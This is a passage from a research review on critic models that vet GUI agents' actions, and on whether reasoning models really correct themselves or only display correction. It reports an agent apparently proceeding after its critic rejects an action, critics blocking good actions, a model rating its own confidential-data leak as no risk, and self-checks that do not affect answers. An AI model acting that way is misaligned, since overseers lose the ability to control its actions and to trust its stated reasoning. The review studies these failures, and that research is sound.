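In OS-Oracle, the agent apparently sees only the critic's verdict, not its reasons. After a "No", the agent proposes another action, up to three times. If the critic still answers "No" after the last attempt, the agent seems to go ahead anyway, which would be wrong for an action such as a payment. With this critic, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, rose from 29.2% to 31.0%. A comparison with random verdicts would show how much of that small gain came from good verdicts and how much from extra attempts.

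GUI-Critic-R1 gives the agent its reasons and a suggested action. On the 116 phone tasks of AndroidWorld, it raised the agent's success rate from 22.4% to 27.6%, a gain of six tasks. An untrained critic of the same size lowered the rate to 20.3%. GPT-4o left it unchanged when it criticised actions before they were taken and raised it to 25.0% when it criticised them afterwards. That gain is only about three tasks, but it fits with the difficulty of judging an action before seeing its result. Because the suggestion is a complete action, the agent can copy it, which is a form of answer leakage.

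HiViG's advice names the type of error and explains how the interface works, leaving the agent to find the right action. Lee and colleagues tested it with two agents:

| Agent and critic | Websites | Phone | Windows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, no critic | 13.0% | 44.2% | 35.7% | 31.0% |
| with GUI-Critic-R1 | 13.6% | 49.3% | 34.4% | 32.4% |
| with HiViG | 25.3% | 51.5% | 38.0% | 38.3% |
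| Gemini-3-Flash, no critic | 30.5% | 58.0% | 35.8% | 41.4% |
| with GUI-Critic-R1 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| with HiViG | 45.5% | 61.6% | 44.2% | 50.4% |

GUI-Critic-R1 helped the weaker agent on phone tasks, which it was trained for, but harmed the stronger agent in every setting tested. This fits the earlier arithmetic of fixes and breaks, which implies that an unchanged critic can go from helping an agent to harming it as the agent improves.

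Much of HiViG's benefit came from the summaries, which aren't critiques of a proposed action. On the website tasks, summaries alone raised Qwen's success rate to 23.4% and Gemini's to 42.9%. Adding the action check raised these rates by another 1.9 and 2.6 points, or three and four tasks out of 154. The check helped more when used without the summaries, raising success rates to 21.4% and 35.1%. The two effects overlap because both parts help an agent that is stuck repeating a useless click.

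The researchers also had an untrained model score two candidate actions at each step and pick the better one. This barely changed average success for either agent. When both candidates are bad, a score can't help the agent find a better one. However, HiViG was also trained, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of advice from that of better judgement.

### Good actions that critics block

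Verdict accuracy doesn't measure how often a critic rejects a good action. In the 2023 Blocksworld study, the critic rejected one of 55 valid plans, and Bohnet and colleagues track this error over successive rounds. Of the three trained critics, only HiViG has a published rate, 1.9% of good actions on Wu and colleagues' test set.

Rates for the others can be estimated from their accuracy and F1 on the same test, assuming that exactly half of the actions are good:

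| Critic | Verdict accuracy | Good actions blocked | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% | about 18% | about 35% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | about 11% | about 30% |
| HiViG | 59.3% | 1.9% | about 20% |
| OS-Oracle | 68.0% | about 14% | about 50% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | about 33% | about 69% |

HiViG and GUI-Critic-R1 have almost the same accuracy, but GUI-Critic-R1 blocks roughly six times as many good actions. HiViG rarely interrupts the agent, so it also misses about four out of five bad actions. OS-Oracle and GPT-5 also have nearly equal accuracy but behave very differently.

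Lee and colleagues report that 89.7% of HiViG's objections on this test were right, and conclude that its interventions are highly reliable. That figure depends on half of the test's actions being bad. If 95 of 100 proposed actions were good, HiViG would, at the same rates, block about two good actions and catch one bad one, so only about a third of its objections would be right. OS-Oracle would block 13 good actions and catch two or three bad ones.

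A false alarm often does little harm, because an agent that proposed one good action may well propose another. This could explain how OS-Oracle's critic raised success despite its false alarms. Confident but wrong advice does more harm, which may be why Gemini performed worse with GUI-Critic-R1.

### Errors that can't be undone

All three projects cite irreversible actions as a reason to check in advance. But their main results weight all errors equally, so an attempt to delete a file counts the same as a pointless scroll. HiViG's training data sort errors into 12 types by cause, such as a misplaced click or a misread icon, rather than by the harm they would do. Bu and colleagues' 11 types also describe causes, although their recovery rates show which errors are hardest to overcome.

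Khullar and colleagues come closest to measuring serious errors separately. They had models rate the security risk of code apart from its correctness, and included scenarios in which an agent could email confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as the model's own action. However, the researchers tested the models' judgement and didn't measure whether a critic prevented any leaks.

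The task success rate doesn't measure how well a critic prevents irreversible mistakes. In one of Wanyan and colleagues' examples, an agent has to rename an audio recording and is about to press the delete button. If a critic stops it and the agent then gives up, the task counts as a failure, just as it would if the agent had deleted the recording. A critic could therefore prevent every serious accident without raising the success rate. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to label which actions can't be undone and report missed errors and false alarms for those actions alone.

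## Whether trained models correct themselves or display correction

Some models criticise their own work without being rewarded for it. Developers train *reasoning models*, such as DeepSeek-R1, by reinforcement learning on whether the final answer is right. Before answering, these models write long reasoning full of phrases such as "wait, let me check". The reward doesn't depend on whether these checks are useful, so the phrases alone don't show that a model is correcting itself.

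### A test for display

A critique or check is *display* if researchers can remove it, replace it or contradict it without changing the final output. Suppose a model is asked for the original price of the coat that costs $80 after a 20% discount. It first calculates $96, then writes "let me check: 80% of $96 is $76.80, so that's wrong" and answers $100. Researchers could delete the check, replace it with a check of another problem (much as Kim and colleagues gave an actor critiques of other drafts), or rewrite it to conclude that $96 is right. If the model still answers $100 in all three cases, the check was display.

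The test is harder to interpret when the model's first answer was right. Removing a check of a right answer shouldn't change the output, however good the checker is, so the test needs wrong answers too. Altering the check to say that a right answer is wrong can work, because a model that uses its checks should then become less sure of its answer. But a capable model might notice that the altered check is false and rightly ignore it. Researchers can limit this by asking for the answer immediately, before the model can reason further.

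### How often reasoning models change an answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what eight open reasoning models do after they reach an answer, using 3,427 responses from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. Four of the models were trained directly with reinforcement learning, and four learned by imitating other models' reasoning.

The language model gpt-oss-120b read each response and listed every line that gave an answer to the question, or a value one trivial step away from it, under instructions not to judge whether the answer was right. A conventional program then compared each listed answer with the true one. People checked 426 of the listed answers and accepted 94%.

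Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive answers a *reflection*. More than 90% of reflections were *confirmatory*, meaning that a right answer stayed right or the same wrong answer came up again. Corrections of a wrong answer mostly made up less than 2%. The text after the first answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens, and it raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These are the accuracies of the first and final answers for five of the models:

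| Model | Average of five sets | AIME 2024 (hard) | MATH-500 (easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% → 90.6% | 89.6% → 90.0% | 95.2% → 98.4% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% → 85.0% | 83.8% → 84.2% | 94.0% → 97.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% → 84.7% | 81.7% → 82.1% | 92.2% → 97.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% → 82.4% | 76.4% → 78.5% | 90.9% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% → 64.4% | 53.3% → 52.1% | 85.2% → 90.8% |

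The 2% figure is not necessarily poor, because a good checker should mostly confirm right answers. By the published averages, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote about 11,000 reflections, but only about 420 of its first answers were wrong, so corrections could have made up at most about 4% of its reflections. The same calculation gives about 20% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which made far more mistakes. A rate near 2% would be poor for the weaker model, but not clearly poor for the stronger one.

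Comparing the gains with the number of wrong first answers is more informative. Across the eight models, the average net gain equals between 7% and 19% of the wrong first answers. SCoRe's net gain on MATH was 11% of its wrong first answers, so the eight models did about as well without special training in correction, though on different problems.

Kang and colleagues also found that most models stated more answers on easy problems than on hard ones, and concluded that the models don't match their reflection to the difficulty of the task. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 6.9 answers per response on MATH-500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024. However, all eight models wrote more tokens after their first answer on AIME 2024 than on MATH-500, so most of them made more but shorter checks on the easy problems.

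Those short checks also seem to work better. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528 had net gains equal to about two-thirds of their wrong first answers, compared with less than 5% on AIME 2024. Some of these corrections may not be real, however. If gpt-oss-120b mistook an intermediate value for a first answer, the data would show a correction that never happened. It made mistakes on about 6% of the answers it listed, which could account for much of the gain on problems that the models nearly always solve.

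The researchers also tried cutting off the reflections by training a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as the model stated an answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the model used 29.9% fewer tokens. When they allowed up to three answers on problems where a second model predicted that reflection would help, accuracy was 81.8% and the model used 24.5% fewer tokens.

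Most of the removed text therefore made no difference to the result, but some of it did. On MATH-500, removing the text raised the error rate from 2.6% to 5.6%. The detector may have caused part of this increase by stopping the model before it had reached an answer.

### Training on more or less reflection

Longer reasoning tends to go with higher accuracy, which is surprising if reflections rarely change the answer. To investigate, Kang and colleagues varied the amount of reflection in the training data. They took correct responses in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the responses off at the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer problems (6,754 at the first answer, 3,405 at the sixth). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

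When the training responses came from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on six answers scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one. Better first answers contributed 3.75 points of that gain and reflection only 0.3, even though the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response. When the training responses came from DeepSeek-R1, first answers contributed 2.65 points and reflection 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which improves its first attempt at new ones.

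Those training responses mostly repeated a right answer, so they offered few corrections to imitate. In a second experiment, the researchers used about 6,000 problems and varied the share of responses with a correction from 0% to 100%. Llama followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% of the time after training with no corrections and 5.3% after training with corrections in every response. For Qwen, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. A model doesn't learn to correct its own mistakes just by imitating corrections, as Kumar and colleagues had found before they developed SCoRe.

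Reinforcement learning on final answers had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. First answers improved by 7.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter model, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. But the trained models had fewer wrong first answers left to correct, so they must have corrected a somewhat larger share of them.

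### Repeating the reasoning instead of diagnosing the mistake

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 277,534 steps of DeepSeek-R1's mathematical reasoning into 17 categories to examine what its checks consist of. A language model labelled most of the steps, and experts labelled 9,841. DeepSeek-R1 often looked for errors but seldom explained their cause or changed its approach as a result.

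One of the exceptions came from a geometry problem that gave the area of part of a triangle as 288, although the coordinates in the diagram's code gave the whole triangle an area of 81. DeepSeek-R1 detected the contradiction, worked out that the coordinates were only for drawing the figure, and started again. This check would probably pass the removal test, because without it the model might have kept using the wrong coordinates.

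The models rarely checked their reasoning after reaching an answer. When they did, DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and in all five it changed only the formatting. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could reveal a mistake. The five formatting changes show that a score can rise after a check even when the model has found no flaw in its reasoning.

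Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning after the first wrong answer and told the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy, with worked examples of each. The model reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%).

The models were therefore able to solve many of the problems that their own checks had left wrong. But Chen and colleagues report no comparison with asking for another attempt, so the request for a diagnosis may not have been what helped. Asking for the cause of an error also tells the model that there is one. Since every case began with a wrong answer, the experiment couldn't measure how many right answers the same instruction would spoil. DeepSeek-R1 solved about 87% of the problems in this study. If the instruction fixed 69% of its wrong answers,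 it would still lower overall accuracy if it spoiled more than about 11% of the right ones.

A newer model, MiniMax-M2, is a partial exception. Its correct responses contained a larger share of error-checking steps than its incorrect ones, which wasn't true of the earlier models. This is only a correlation, and MiniMax-M2 still rarely explained what had gone wrong.

### Repeating a fault after explaining it

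Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested self-critique on a task with many possible answers. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write trick questions like those in a well-known psychological test. In one question from the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

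Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy the published test. In half the sessions the models invented questions, and in the other half they looked for existing trick questions. Three language models judged every question, and a question failed if any of them objected. The model that submitted the questions then explained each failure, wrote advice for itself and tried again.

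The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but it could only rise because the models retried only the questions that had failed. About 27% of the retries succeeded, not much more than the 23% of first attempts. Of the retries that failed, 85.4% failed for the same type of reason as before.

A few types of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a repeat rate of 74.7%. A model that used its own explanation should repeat the fault it had just described less often than that, but the models repeated it more often. In one session, o4-mini picked a riddle about lily pads and reasoned that it wasn't part of the published test, although it is one of the test's standard questions. On the retry, it gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again.

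The study also included a version of the removal test, in which the model replaced its answers to the failed questions without writing any advice. This worked about as well as first writing keywords or step-by-step instructions, so those two kinds of self-critique look like display. Writing an explanation first worked better on average, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant for six of the eight models.

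When models invented questions, about 13% of retries succeeded, compared with 17% of first attempts. When they looked for existing questions, about 44% of retries succeeded, compared with 29% of first attempts. That improvement may have come just from learning that the first choice had failed. The judges supplied that information, so the study tests whether models can act on a verdict, not whether they can find their own errors. The judges' labels also agreed only moderately with people's (a kappa of 0.54), and a mistaken judge could reject a good question twice for the same reason.

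### Errors that look like someone else's

A model may leave an error uncorrected because the error is in its own output, even if it is able to correct it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continued. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer was 3. The model corrected the error when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own response.

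Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A value of 0% means the position of the error makes no difference, and 100% means the model never recovers from an error in its own response. Fourteen open models without reasoning training averaged 64.5%. Khullar and colleagues found a related bias when models rated actions they had just taken.

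Tsui traces the blind spot to the training data. In most ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that could introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0% on average. On school mathematics, the blind spot fell from 97.1% to 34.7%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of going back over its work.

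Reasoning models had a small blind spot. In some cases it was negative, meaning that they corrected errors in their own responses more often than errors in the user's message. This is the main evidence that outcome-based training reduces the blind spot, but it is indirect, because Tsui's experiment used imitation, not reinforcement learning, and reasoning models differ from other models in more than the reward used in training.

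Results for Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without long reasoning, complicate the explanation. It correctly answered 89.4% of the problems with a planted error when it reasoned at length, and 4.5% when it didn't. Both modes are in the same trained model, so training had not removed the blind spot altogether. The model improved only when it used long reasoning, where it had learned to check itself.

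Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot of the 14 other models by 89.3%, without any training. A word that looks like a mere display of correction can therefore cause a real correction in a model that would otherwise have stopped.

The blind spot is much harder to measure for natural errors. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may be unable to recognise the rest wherever they appear. The same faulty reasoning that produced a mistake may also lead the model to approve it, which could explain why reasoning models recover easily from planted errors but seldom overturn their own first answers in Kang and colleagues' data.

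### Altering single steps and banning "wait"

Kang and colleagues counted a correction only if it came after the first full answer. If a model fixes a mistake halfway through a calculation, the fix shows up only as a better first answer. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from better checking along the way.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of more than a million pieces of reasoning. These changes were rare, didn't become more frequent with training and seldom improved accuracy. Triggering such a change from outside when the model was very uncertain did reliably help, much as adding "Wait" did. However, their study concerns changes of strategy and may miss routine repairs of arithmetic.

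Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested individual steps wherever they occurred. They changed the numbers in a step slightly, made the model answer at once, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needed the step, and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without their support. A step's score is

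½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second. The changes are 0.30 and 0.10, so the score is 0.20. Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that it has almost no effect.

On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct self-check, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

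The Nemotron model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when high-scoring steps were removed. This is good evidence that much of the text is display. A low score for a single step is weaker evidence, because if a model checks the same result three times, altering any one check may have no effect even if removing all three would.

Words that often signal self-correction, such as "wait" and "hmm", matter less than the checking itself. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) prevented two small reasoning models from writing these two words and about 30 others. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did better on three of four tests. Its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 41.5% on a broad test of academic subjects, for example, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5%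 on school mathematics.

The models often kept checking their work using words other than "wait". In one response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", then reread the problem and revised its answer. The number of times a model writes "wait" is therefore a poor measure of how much it checks.

Yu and colleagues also tried telling the model to write formally and avoid those words. On school mathematics, this removed much of the 7-billion-parameter model's checking as well, and accuracy fell 3.5 points to 87.7%. Qwen3-8B lost a similar 3.8 points when Kang and colleagues cut its reasoning short, though Yu's instruction may have changed more than the checking.

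Banning the words may have produced the gains on harder problems simply by helping the model finish within the token limit. Yu and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, but in Kang and colleagues' data the same 7-billion-parameter model needed an average of 7,259 tokens to reach its first answer on AIME 2024.

None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026. Zhao and colleagues' results for Kimi-K2.6 are among the most recent. Closed models are harder to examine. Chen and colleagues chose open models because their reasoning is shown unaltered, and Tsui notes that researchers can't write the start of a response for most closed models. They could with Claude Sonnet 4, which had a blind spot of 41.4%.

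### Where a second look helps

Some newer models correct themselves. In Stav and colleagues' study, asking five models to revise their answers on easily checked logic formulas removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

The study had no condition in which the model made an unguided second attempt. However, Mistral Large corrected half of its wrong solutions and made only 6% of its right ones wrong. If it had been changing answers without checking them, it would probably have made many more right ones wrong. On a hard reasoning test, self-correction tended to help more in the parts where other models rated the answers easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65).

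On tasks that are harder to check, revisions can change the output often but improve it very little. On a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Removing these revisions would have changed about a fifth of the results, so they were more than display, but they raised accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words. It replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.
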